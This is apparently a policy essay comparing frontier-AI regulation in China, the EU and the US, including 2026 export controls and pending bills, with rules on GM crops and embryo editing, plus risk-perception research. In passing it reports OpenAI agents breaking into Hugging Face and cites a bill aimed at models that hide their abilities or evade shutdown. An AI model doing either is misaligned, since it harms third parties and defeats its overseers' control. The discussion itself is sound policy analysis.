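China was the first major power to check chatbots before release. Under measures that took effect on 15 August 2023, a company must assess the security of a generative AI service able to influence public opinion and register it with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, before offering it to the public. Registration is formally a filing, but in practice the company cannot launch until officials have tried out the model and accepted the filing.

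A technical standard from February 2024 requires the company to write at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and to show that at least 90 per cent of a sample of the model's answers are acceptable. The company must also list at least 500 questions that the model ought to refuse, and show that the model refuses 95 per cent of them. Officials can order a company that skips registration to suspend its service. They had registered 302 services by the end of 2024, so many chatbots are available despite the requirement.

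On paper, China's system resembles Europe's treatment of GM crops, since the developer needs permission and carries the burden of proof. But the Chinese authorities are mainly concerned with forbidden speech. The standard's first group of risks covers violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The measures exempt research and any service not offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can train a model with dangerous hacking capabilities without registering it. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida, calls the system a veto over which AI products Chinese citizens can use and what those products may tell them. The institute opposes any American review before release, but its description of the Chinese system is fair.

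### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, which came into force on 1 August 2024 and applies in stages, mostly regulates AI by use. Since February 2025 it has banned a few uses in the EU, including scoring people on their social behaviour, building facial-recognition databases from pictures scraped off the internet, and inferring emotions in workplaces and schools except for medical or safety reasons. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. These are outright bans, like those on embryo editing, but they cover narrow practices and do not affect general chatbots.

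The Act classes other uses as high-risk, including ranking job applicants, deciding who gets credit and controlling the safety of products such as lifts. Before selling such a system, the developer must document how it works, manage its risks, make human oversight possible and certify that it complies. For most of these uses the developer assesses its own system, and officials look at it only afterwards, if at all. The fine for non-compliance is up to €15 million or 3 per cent of turnover.

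Legislators added rules for general-purpose models to the EU's AI Act late in the negotiations, as they realised that one model could serve thousands of uses. Since August 2025, a company releasing a new general-purpose model in Europe has had to write technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer of such a model must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It must also test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, guard the model against theft and report serious incidents. Most of the large developers have signed a voluntary code of practice, under which they send a safety report to the Commission's AI Office before releasing such a model, but they do not need the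 office's approval to release it.

The European Commission could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026. It can now fine a developer up to 3 per cent of turnover, demand access to a model, and require the company to withdraw it. Earlier that year, when European officials wanted to examine Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking skills, they needed the company's consent. The Commission confirmed on 1 June that it had reached an agreement for access, according to PPC Land (2026).

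#### The digital omnibus

In November 2025 the Commission proposed to delay parts of the Act in a package known as the digital omnibus, largely because the technical standards that companies needed to comply were not ready. The final text, Regulation 2026/1744, was published on 24 July 2026 and entered into force on 27 July, according to the law firm Cooley. That was eleven days after the new regulation on gene-edited plants and six days before most of the high-risk duties were due to apply. Those duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

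The omnibus also banned AI that makes sexual images of real people without their consent and AI that makes child sexual abuse material. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator. Generative services already on the market had until the same date to mark their output as artificial in a machine-readable form.

Developers of frontier models gained little from the delay, and Europe gave much more relief to companies selling hiring software. When governments approved the text in June, ComplexDiscovery noted that the AI Office would still take up its full enforcement role on 2 August. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists an expansion of that role among the omnibus's eight main changes.

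### American law before 2026

In October 2023 President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to make companies tell the government when they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold, and share the results of their safety tests. Companies did not have to wait for a response, and most of the order was addressed to federal agencies (AGORA, *Executive Order on the Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use*). President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

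California's legislature tried to go further in August 2024, when it passed SB 1047, a bill covering models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. The developer would have had to write a safety plan, build in a way to shut the model down and hire an outside auditor each year. It would still have decided whether to release the model, but it could not have released one that posed an unreasonable risk of mass casualties or of at least $500 million in damage, and the state's attorney general could have sued if it did.

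Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, regardless of whether they were used in high-risk settings, and that a smaller model might be just as dangerous. Kershen and Miller had similarly objected that rules for GM crops applied because of the technique used, not the danger posed. The objection is weaker against SB 1047, because the amount of computing used to train a model roughly predicts what it can do.

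A year later Newsom signed SB 53, which kept the computing threshold but dropped the prohibition. Since January 2026 a developer with revenue above $500 million has had to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also publish a report that includes its risk assessment before or when it releases a new frontier model. It has 15 days to tell the state about a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The fine is up to $1 million per violation, which is small for companies of this size.

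New York's RAISE Act was similarly weakened within a single bill. The version that passed the legislature in June 2025 prohibited releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that legislators rewrite it to resemble California's law, but with a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The act takes effect in January 2027. In spring 2026 the Illinois legislature passed SB 315, which differs from the other two laws by requiring independent audits, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. None of the three states requires companies to get approval before releasing a model.

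#### Attempts to override the states

In May 2025, before most of these state laws existed, the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the moratorium.

Trump then tried to reach the same result by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to sue states over their AI laws and the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, gives 11 March 2026 as the deadline for the list. States on it could lose some federal broadband money. Such an order cannot repeal a state law, and the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) pointed out that whether the government can legally withhold money depends on the statute behind each funding programme. The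 order also asked the Federal Trade Commission for a policy on state laws that make developers alter "truthful outputs", but that policy would not override those laws either.

Only Congress could override state AI laws, and in March 2026 the White House sent it four pages of recommendations. In June Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft bill that would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). DLA Piper (2026) thought the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers. By then the administration had become interested in controlling the models itself.

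### The June 2026 order and the export controls

Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026 and described what it could do in finding and exploiting flaws in software. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order in response. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives the text, which works in three steps:

1. Officials develop a classified test of how well AI models can carry out cyberattacks, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models".
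2. The developer may give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose together which partners get it early, so that hospitals, banks and utilities can repair their systems first.

The trigger depends on the product, whereas Europe and California use computing thresholds. The 30 days come before release to selected partners, so the public may wait longer. Participation is voluntary, and the order sets no penalty for a company that declines. Under section 3(c), nothing in the section authorises a mandatory licence or "preclearance" for new models.

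Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department used another method to control a release. It sent Anthropic an "is-informed" letter, which tells one company that it needs a licence for a particular export without setting a rule for everyone else. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the letter covered the Mythos and Fable models and treated giving any foreigner access as an export, even if the foreigner worked for Anthropic. Wilful violation of export controls is a crime punishable by up to twenty years in prison.

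The letter did not forbid Americans to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic disabled both models for everyone, presumably because it could not check every user's nationality. The government did not publish the letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) reports that, according to Anthropic, the letter cited "national security authorities". In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that other departments had not reviewed the decision and that the law did not require them to, S&P Global (2026) reported.

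The Commerce Department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Bove (2026) called the outcome "a fragile truce" in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*.

On 26 June, while the controls were in force, OpenAI announced that at the government's request it would first release GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners. It had shared their names with officials. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said the company had planned to open the model to everyone that day. Twelve days later, on 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had given "the green light" for a broad launch.

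### Whether this amounts to licensing

Adam Conner, a former technology lobbyist who now works on policy at the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) that the government's controls on AI models amount to licensing. He concedes that no single step created a licensing regime, but says the government now sets a standard for models, influences who gets early access and decides when the public may have them. After 12 June, he argues, no developer could regard the government's requests as optional. Conner thinks the controls on Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to the secrecy and to leaving such a power with a president who has a record of punishing opponents. Since February the administration had also been fighting Anthropic in court over its attempt to label the company a "supply chain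 risk".

*What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank on the right, had reached the same conclusion by 26 June. Its author had predicted when Trump signed the order that the voluntary programme would become involuntary, and saw the treatment of Fable and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The main reason for doubt comes from a Just Security essay on the June order, whose author argued that compulsory preclearance would be unlawful without a statute and expected courts to stop it at once. This is probably right about the order, but Commerce instead used export-control powers that Congress had already granted. When a company gives way within days, no court rules on whether those powers extend that far.

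The White House says it finalised the voluntary framework on 1 August, but it has not published the text. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) describes a lawsuit that the campaign group Protect Democracy filed on 1 September to obtain the framework, the names of the participating companies and the legal basis. When *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) appeared in the legal publication Lawfare on 13 October, outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered or whether a participating company could also share its model with foreign governments.

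Conner is right that officials have exercised the central power of a licensing authority, since they held back one model until they were satisfied and took two others off the market. No law ordered Europe's moratorium on GM crops either. But companies seeking approval for a crop could rely on a statute that set out a procedure and required officials to decide, which is how Pioneer won its case over maize 1507. An AI developer has no application to file, no published standard to meet and no written decision to appeal. The American arrangement is therefore much faster than Europe's but far less predictable, and outsiders cannot tell who bears the burden of proof.

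### Bills before Congress

Obernolte and Trahan introduced a revised bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July 2026. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes duties that increase with the size of the company. Every developer of a model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would publish a report on its capabilities and risks by the day of release. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish a safety framework, follow it, and undergo a yearly audit. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending, would have to retain a licensed outside verifier with access to their records at any time. Each violation would carry a penalty of up to $1 million a day.

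The verifier would judge whether the company's precautions are good enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. That is close to the FDA's standard for new drugs, but an AI developer, unlike a drug company, could release its product before the assessment is finished. To order the developer to stop, the Secretary of Commerce would have to find that the model presents an imminent catastrophic risk, and would bear the burden of justifying the order at a hearing. The penalty for defying the order would be up to $10 million a day.

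The bill would make this the only way for any federal official to restrict a model on those grounds, so it might have prevented the letter to Anthropic, depending on how a court interpreted the government's appeal to national security.

On 16 October, Politico published a rival draft that Anthropic had been showing to congressional offices in confidence. The two proposals use similar definitions of catastrophe but give the government very different powers.

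| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks the developer | Verifiers with a licence from the Commerce Department | Evaluators who register with the department and certify themselves |
| Who can block a model | The Secretary of Commerce | A federal court, if the department petitions it |
| Harm that justifies a block | At least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage |
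| Can officials tighten the standards later? | Yes, by regulation | No |
| State laws on frontier AI | Overridden | Overridden, and states could not suspend a model over catastrophic risk |

Anthropic's draft bill would let a developer pay its evaluator as long as the fee did not depend on the result, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). An evaluator who found an imminent danger would have 72 hours to report it. The Commerce Department would then need to build its own case, and the court would decide "without deference" to the department or the evaluator.

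Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, argues that Anthropic's draft bill could make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is under existing law. A court deciding whether to block a model would have to consider how the block might harm the developer, its users and the public, but the draft does not mention the harm of leaving the model available. Hashim also quotes a lawyer's warning that evaluators without standards to meet would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audit. In Hashim's view, the draft is better than the FRONTIER Act on company security and on AI that automates AI research, and its caution about government power is easy to understand because Anthropic had just had two models shut down by letter.

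Anthropic said it would revise the draft (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough". He added that the draft did not contain everything the company hoped to see in law. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and criticises this statement.

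Other members of Congress want stricter measures. According to Rep. Lieu's office, an AI "kill switch" bill in the House would let the Secretary of Homeland Security slow down or shut off a model that hides its abilities, evades a shutdown order, or causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Those thresholds for deaths and damage are far lower than the FRONTIER Act's, though some of the bill's triggers apply only after the harm has happened. In 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed requiring companies to take part in a federal testing programme before releasing the most powerful models, which would have come closer to pre-market authorisation than anything else in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders's proposal to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, is the one that most resembles the bans on embryo editing.

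None of these bills has become law. In mid-September, Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their AI bill (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*), but the Senate had no timetable for voting on any of the three main proposals before it (Stanciuc, 2026, *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*). Two weeks later, talks on a joint Senate bill had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). The FRONTIER Act is still with the House Energy and Commerce Committee (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*). Any bill that has not passed when a new Congress convenes in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

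## The view that the contrast is overstated

Comparing GM maize in Europe with a chatbot in the United States means comparing two governments as well as two technologies. American farmers have planted GM crops on a huge scale since the 1990s, and Europe has a long and demanding law on AI. Part of the apparent contrast between biotechnology and AI may therefore come from differences between European and American regulation.

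### Five regimes compared

The table applies the five questions to crops and frontier AI on each side of the Atlantic. Heritable editing has one column because most countries with a policy on it have the same rule. "Yes" is the more precautionary answer to every question, including the one about the process trigger, which covers a whole technology at once.

| | EU transgenic crops | US transgenic crops | Heritable editing | EU frontier AI | US frontier AI |
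|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must the developer get approval before release? | Yes. Nobody may sell or plant one without consent | Partly. Many need clearance for planting, but the food does not | Yes, and officials cannot grant it | No. The developer only notifies the Commission | Partly. No statute requires it, but officials held up three models in June 2026 |
| Does the developer bear the burden of proof? | Yes. The applicant must show that the plant is safe | Partly. It does for planting, but not for food | Yes, and no proof is enough | Partly. It must test for risks and reduce them, but the Commission has to act to restrict a model | Unclear. The government has published no standard |
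| Does the process trigger the rule? | Yes. Gene transfer does, whatever the trait | Partly. Using DNA from a plant pest triggers one of the reviews | Yes. Editing does, whichever gene it changes | Yes. The main test is the computing power used in training | Partly. States use computing power, and the federal order uses hacking ability |
| Is there an outright ban? | Partly. Countries can ban cultivation at home | No. Officials can clear any crop | Yes. 75 of the 96 countries with a policy prohibit it, five with exceptions | Partly. The law bans nine uses but no model | No. Congress has banned no model |
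| Must the seller label it? | Yes. Even refined oil needs a label | Partly. Highly refined ingredients are exempt | Does not apply, as nobody sells a product | Yes. Chatbots must disclose that they are AI | Partly. Some states require disclosure, but no federal law does |

European rules on crops and the rules on heritable editing each clearly meet four criteria, European AI rules clearly meet two, and American rules on crops and AI clearly meet none. By this count, Europe is stricter than the United States about both crops and AI, and European AI rules are stricter than American crop rules.

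The American record on crops is the best evidence for the sceptics. Kenneally and O'Farrell report in *Comparison of U.S. GMO Regulation and E.U. GMO Regulation* that by 2015 the United States had approved more than 100 GM crops with a single engineered trait, while the EU had approved fewer than 40. By April 2025, more than 90 per cent of the maize, cotton and soya grown in the United States came from GM seed. Americans have eaten the products of genetic engineering for thirty years under light rules, which is hard to explain if the technology alarms people by its nature.

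Kenneally and O'Farrell also argue that the two systems are converging, because the United States adopted a GM label in 2016 and the EU has moved to relax its rules for some gene-edited plants. This is partly right, but a transgenic crop still needs full authorisation in Europe.

#### How precautionary is the EU's AI Act?

*AI Act*, the European Commission's official guide to the law, lists nine prohibited practices, including attempts to predict whether a particular person will commit a crime. The law bans them without requiring proof of harm in a given case. Some lawyers think the Act goes too far. Vera Lúcia Raposo objects to its heavy demands on high-risk systems and, in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026), calls the 2026 omnibus changes "more cosmetic than real".

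The Commission has also begun to use its powers over general-purpose models. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that it sent developers its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026. On 11 September a journalist asked about recent incidents with OpenAI's agents, some of which had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The Commission's spokesman, Thomas Regnier, answered that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

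But a recall comes after release, and regulators have to find out about the problem first. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post, according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026). The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), records that the bodies writing the technical standards missed two deadlines in 2025 and had since published only one of the standards that developers of high-risk systems need.

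EFSA, by contrast, receives a company's data on a new maize before anyone in Europe can buy it. The count of yeses makes the AI Act look stricter than it is, because Europe's two yeses for AI are for the trigger and the label, and neither keeps a product off the market. Even American crop law is stricter than the AI Act on approval before release. Region explains some of the contrast, but within each region the written law requires more permission for crops than for frontier models. Region explains even less about embryos, because Germany, Britain, China and, in practice, the United States all forbid clinics to implant edited ones.

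### Is Europe more cautious in general?

David Vogel, an American political scientist, argues that Europeans became more cautious than Americans, at least in their laws, though the table could suggest that they always were. In *The Politics of Precaution* (2012), he finds that American health, safety and environmental rules were stricter than European ones between 1960 and 1990, and that the positions then reversed. He gives examples in an essay for The Regulatory Review. Before 1990 the United States led on new drugs, car emissions and chemicals that damage the ozone layer. After 1990 Europe led on hormones in beef, antibiotics in animal feed, industrial chemicals and GM crops.

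Vogel chose his cases, and a different choice might have led to a different conclusion. To avoid this problem, Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues (2005), in *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States*, drew theirs at random. They worked as follows:

1. They collected risks from hundreds of published lists and merged duplicates, which left 2,878.
2. They drew 100 at random and looked up the European and American rules on each for every year from 1970 to 2004.
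3. For each year, a risk scored +1 if the European rules were stricter, −1 if the American rules were, and 0 if they were equal or the researchers could not tell.
4. Two of the researchers scored every risk independently, settled their differences by discussion, and weighted each score by their confidence in it, from 0 to 3.
5. They averaged the yearly scores, so that a risk could end up anywhere between −1 and +1.

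Fabry and Garbasso (2014), in *The Reality of Precaution*, list the results for all 100 risks. Genetic engineering and three related entries each scored +0.29. A risk would get that score if, for example, Europe had been stricter in all fifteen years from 1990 to 2004 and the researchers' confidence had been two out of three (15/35 × 2/3 ≈ 0.29). Drink-driving scored +0.83 and smoking −0.51.

The average over all 100 risks was +0.04 with the confidence weights and −0.02 without them. Neither figure differs significantly from zero. But Hammitt and colleagues found a small shift towards greater European precaution after about 1990. Between the first five years and the last five, the average rose by 0.06 with the weights and 0.12 without, equivalent to three to six risks in every hundred switching from stricter American rules to stricter European ones. In all, 21 risks moved towards greater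 European precaution and 14 towards greater American precaution.

Parts of the study's design favour a finding of no difference. Missing information counted as a tie, and for 12 of the 100 risks the researchers found no rules at all. They compared laws as enacted, without checking whether anyone enforced them. The scores recorded which side was stricter but not by how much, so a slightly tougher standard counted the same as a ban.

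#### The argument over famous cases

Wiener, Hammitt and other scholars published a longer study in 2011 as a book, also called *The Reality of Precaution*. Wiener, Swedlow and colleagues replied to reviewers in *Better Ways to Study Regulatory Elephants* (2013). They argued that studies of only prominent risks may describe each case accurately but cannot show how typical it is. Only five of the 100 risks they studied followed the full reversal that Vogel described. When they counted only risks caused by business, which Vogel said was his subject, the share was still about 6 per cent.

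Vogel suggested that the shift would look larger if important risks counted for more. This complaint is fair, because the average gives snowboarding the same weight as genetic engineering. Wiener and colleagues answered that tobacco and fine particles in the air, which harm health more than almost anything else either book discusses, have both faced stricter American rules since 1990. Their answer works if importance means the number of deaths. But GM crops are important because of politics, and a region could be stricter than another about the risks that voters argue over without being stricter about the rest, which neither study measured.

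Both sides agree that Europe has been stricter than the United States about GM food since 1990, so the dispute matters less for crops. They disagree about whether Europe is more precautionary in general, and on that question the random sample is better evidence than Vogel's chosen cases. According to Fabry and Garbasso's case study in the book, the United States was more precautionary than Europe on embryonic stem cell research, which counts against the view that Europe is more cautious about biotechnology as a whole.

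The warning about famous cases also applies to any comparison of maize, embryos and chatbots, since people chose these three because they stand out. Regulators have treated other biotechnology much like the products it replaced. Human insulin made by engineered bacteria, for example, went through ordinary drug approval in the United States in 1982. So one cannot conclude from these three cases that governments are strict about biology and relaxed about software.

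But Hammitt and colleagues compared Europe with the United States, and their comparison does not show whether either government regulated genetic engineering more strictly than computing. Their data also end in 2004. If Europe has no general habit of caution, its treatment of transgenic crops is harder to explain.

### Is AI at an earlier stage?

Another possibility is that AI will go through the same stages of regulation as genetic engineering and has not reached the strict one yet. Kenneally and O'Farrell date the first genetically modified organism to 1973, when scientists transferred DNA between bacteria. Five European governments announced their block on new GM crops 26 years later, in 1999, and the directive that replaced Europe's first GMO law followed in 2001. If we date frontier AI from ChatGPT's release in November 2022, it is about as old in 2026 as gene splicing was in 1977. Congress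 was then considering bills to regulate private biotechnology companies, but it passed none of them. An observer in 1977 might have concluded that governments would leave genetic engineering to guidelines and voluntary compliance.

The parallel is less convincing if timing is measured from when products went on sale. Europe required approval for GMOs in 1990, and the first GM food, a slow-softening tomato, went on sale in the United States in 1994. Germany made it a crime to alter human reproductive cells more than twenty years before anyone used CRISPR to edit genes. Legislators therefore acted on both technologies before there was anything to buy. AI products went on sale years ago without an approval requirement in Europe or the United States, so by this measure AI regulation is already later than biotechnology regulation was.

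AI has also spread much faster. GM crops spread quickly by the standards of farming, from about 4 million acres worldwide in 1996 to almost 147 million in 2002, according to figures Kenneally and O'Farrell quote. But hardly any of that land was in Europe, and the governments that blocked new approvals in 1999 took away nothing that European shoppers were used to buying. ChatGPT reached more than 1.2 billion weekly users in under four years. Any government that withdrew it would be taking a familiar tool away from a large part of its population.

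This makes a strict phase less likely but does not rule it out. Europe's moratorium left approved crops on the market, and a government could also hold back new models while letting people keep the old ones. The export controls on Anthropic's models went further but lasted only about eighteen days.

Biotechnology rules have loosened as well as tightened. The NIH soon relaxed its guidelines, and Europe loosened its law on some gene-edited plants in 2026. Anyone who predicts that AI regulation will follow the same course therefore has to specify whether it will tighten or loosen next.

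### Which contrast survives

Biotechnology and AI still differ in whether developers need permission before release. In the EU, a company must show that a transgenic crop is safe before anyone may sell or plant it. Most countries with a policy on heritable human genome editing forbid it regardless of the evidence. No statute in Europe or the United States requires the developer of a frontier model to get approval before releasing it.

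Genetically modified crops in the United States fit this contrast only in part, because food made from them needs no approval. China checks chatbots before their public launch, though mostly for forbidden speech. American officials have delayed frontier models since June 2026, but under general export powers and through informal requests. European law on AI now includes labelling rules, bans on particular uses, and powers to withdraw a product already on sale, so little contrast remains on those points.

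## The view that dread and unfamiliarity explain the difference

Cars kill far more Americans than nuclear power does, but when psychologists surveyed Americans in the 1970s, many rated nuclear power the greater risk. The psychologists concluded that people judge a hazard by the kind of harm it might do as well as by the number of deaths. A hazard seems worse if it could kill thousands at once, if nobody can control it, or if it is new and its effects are hard to see.

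This research suggests that biotechnology met stricter regulation because people dreaded genetic engineering, found it unfamiliar, and therefore wanted developers to prove it safe. They dreaded AI less, or got used to it sooner, so they demanded less of its developers.

### How people rated thirty hazards

Researchers call this approach the psychometric paradigm, because it explains perceived risk by people's ratings of a hazard's qualities. Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and three colleagues introduced it in 1978 with a study of 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic organisation. Slovic, Fischhoff and Sarah Lichtenstein described the work in *Rating the Risks*, by which time they had added students, members of a business club and risk experts. The procedure had five steps:

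1. Participants ordered 30 activities and technologies from least to most risky. They gave the safest a score of 10 and scaled the others to match, so that a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky.
2. They rated each item on nine qualities, which *Why Do Countries Regulate Environmental Health Risks Differently?* lists. These include whether people face the risk voluntarily, how soon the harm appears, how well science understands it, how new it is, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.
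3. The psychologists averaged the ratings in each group, which gave every hazard nine average scores.
4. They calculated how closely each pair of qualities went together across the 30 hazards. Risks that people faced voluntarily, for example, also tended to be well known and controllable.
5. They used factor analysis, a statistical method for finding a few underlying scales behind many related ones, to reduce the nine qualities to two factors. Each hazard then had two scores, and the psychologists could plot it as a point on a map.

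A hazard scores high on dread when people rate it as uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. It scores high on unfamiliarity, which the literature calls "unknown risk", when they rate it as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects and unknown to science. Later studies repeatedly found a third factor, the number of people exposed, but it has received less attention.

The experts' risk ratings closely followed the number of people each activity killed in a year, while other people's ratings did so only moderately. Slovic and his colleagues could predict the League members' and students' ratings almost perfectly from their average ratings of dread and lethality and the number of deaths they expected in a normal year and in a disastrous one.

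Participants rated nuclear power at or near the worst end of the scale for every undesirable quality. Almost 40 per cent thought it would kill more than 10,000 people in a disastrous year, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, an official American assessment, had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths, and that the odds against it happening in the coming year were about two million to one. Participants may also have counted cancers that appear decades later, which the figure for prompt deaths excludes, and this could explain part of the gap.

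Participants found X-rays more familiar, more voluntary and less dreadful than nuclear power, although both expose people to radiation. Radiation alone therefore does not explain their reactions. A patient agrees to an X-ray and understands its purpose, while a family living near a reactor may feel that somebody else made the decision.

### DNA technology on the map

Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) presented a larger map of 81 hazards. Nuclear reactor accidents were at the far end of the dread scale. DNA technology was near the extreme of unfamiliarity and somewhat above average on dread. The higher a hazard scored on dread, the more people wanted its risks reduced and the more they wanted strict regulation to reduce them. Unfamiliarity predicted these preferences less well. Slovic thought that DNA technology shared several of the qualities that made nuclear power hard to manage, and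 warned that it might face the same opposition after an accident.

GM crops seem to fit the description. A shopper cannot see or taste an inserted gene, any harm might take years to appear, and nobody could remove a gene once it had spread to wild plants. Embryo editing would probably score higher on dread because its risks are involuntary and heritable, though the map predates any practical method.

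But Slovic's participants were Americans, and the United States went on to regulate GM crops lightly. High unfamiliarity and slightly above-average dread were evidently not enough to produce precautionary rules. A defender of the view can answer that Europeans came to dread GM crops more than Americans did, especially once the food scandals of the 1990s had damaged their trust in regulators. This is plausible, but in that explanation the scandals caused the difference between the two continents, and dread was how they affected policy.

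### What the view requires of AI

Slovic's finding about regulation amounts to a rough equation:

wish for strict regulation = a + b × dread + c × unfamiliarity

Here b is larger than c. The equation can explain why AI met fewer rules only if, when legislators were deciding, AI scored lower than biotechnology on at least one factor and did not score enough higher on the other to cancel the difference.

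The obvious reason to expect a lower score for AI is that people use it every day. Someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe has chosen to use it, sees the answer immediately and can close the window if it looks wrong. ChatGPT had been available for twenty months when the EU's AI Act came into force, whereas Europe wrote its first GMO law before any GM food was on sale.

However, using a chatbot mainly makes AI more familiar, and familiarity matters less than dread. Suppose that b, the weight on dread, is 2 and c, the weight on unfamiliarity, is 1, and that AI scores two points lower than GM crops on unfamiliarity but one point higher on dread. The two differences cancel out, so we would expect people to want equally strict rules for both.

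AI could easily score higher on dread. Job applicants do not choose to have software rank them, and patients do not agree to the risk that an AI-assisted cyberattack will shut down their hospital. If AI systems escaped human control, as some researchers fear, the harm would be involuntary, catastrophic and unlike anything science has studied. The view therefore works much better if people think of AI as the chatbot on their phone than if they think of what future models might do.

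### How people see AI

The best test would be to have the same people rate AI and gene technology on the original scales, but nobody appears to have published such a study. *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) cites psychometric studies of gene technology and GM food, and applies the method to AI in Germany. The studies differ in their respondents, questions and years, so their results should not be plotted on one map.

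In *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception and Their Differential Association*, Rafe, Baitullah and Das (2026) describe AI as typically high in novelty and low in perceived control, which would put it close to DNA technology. However, they took this description from earlier literature and did not measure either factor. They sorted 5,255 American adults into groups by their answers to nine questions about AI in a Pew Research Center survey. The largest group, "Concerned Pragmatists", made up 43 per cent, and another 29 per cent were in a group called "Extreme Alarm".

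Those figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that AI met few rules because people felt relaxed about it. But the more alarmed groups also considered speeding, drunk driving and other dangers on local roads more serious. Some of their alarm about AI may therefore reflect a general tendency to worry.

A smaller American study had a similar result. In October 2025 Clearer Thinking, an organisation that studies beliefs and decision-making, asked 403 people about 16 AI concerns, from low-quality content to superintelligence. Its factor analysis found one strongly dominant factor, meaning that people who worried about one problem with AI tended to worry about the rest. This is consistent with Slovic's two factors, because he compared hazards with one another, while Clearer Thinking compared people.

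#### The risks people put first

Most people's main worries about AI concern ordinary harms. In a 2023 poll by the UK's Office for National Statistics, the public's top three concerns about AI were disinformation, use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime, followed by worse customer service. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan et al., 2026) compares that poll with its own mid-2024 survey of 4,260 AI researchers. The researchers chose the same top three, and only 3 per cent of those who described their greatest worry in their own words named existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable disaster.

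*Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, lists job losses, privacy and loss of control as the main concerns. In one international survey it covers, 53 per cent of respondents thought AI would eliminate more jobs than it created. In an American one, 12 per cent feared catastrophic results from highly capable AI.

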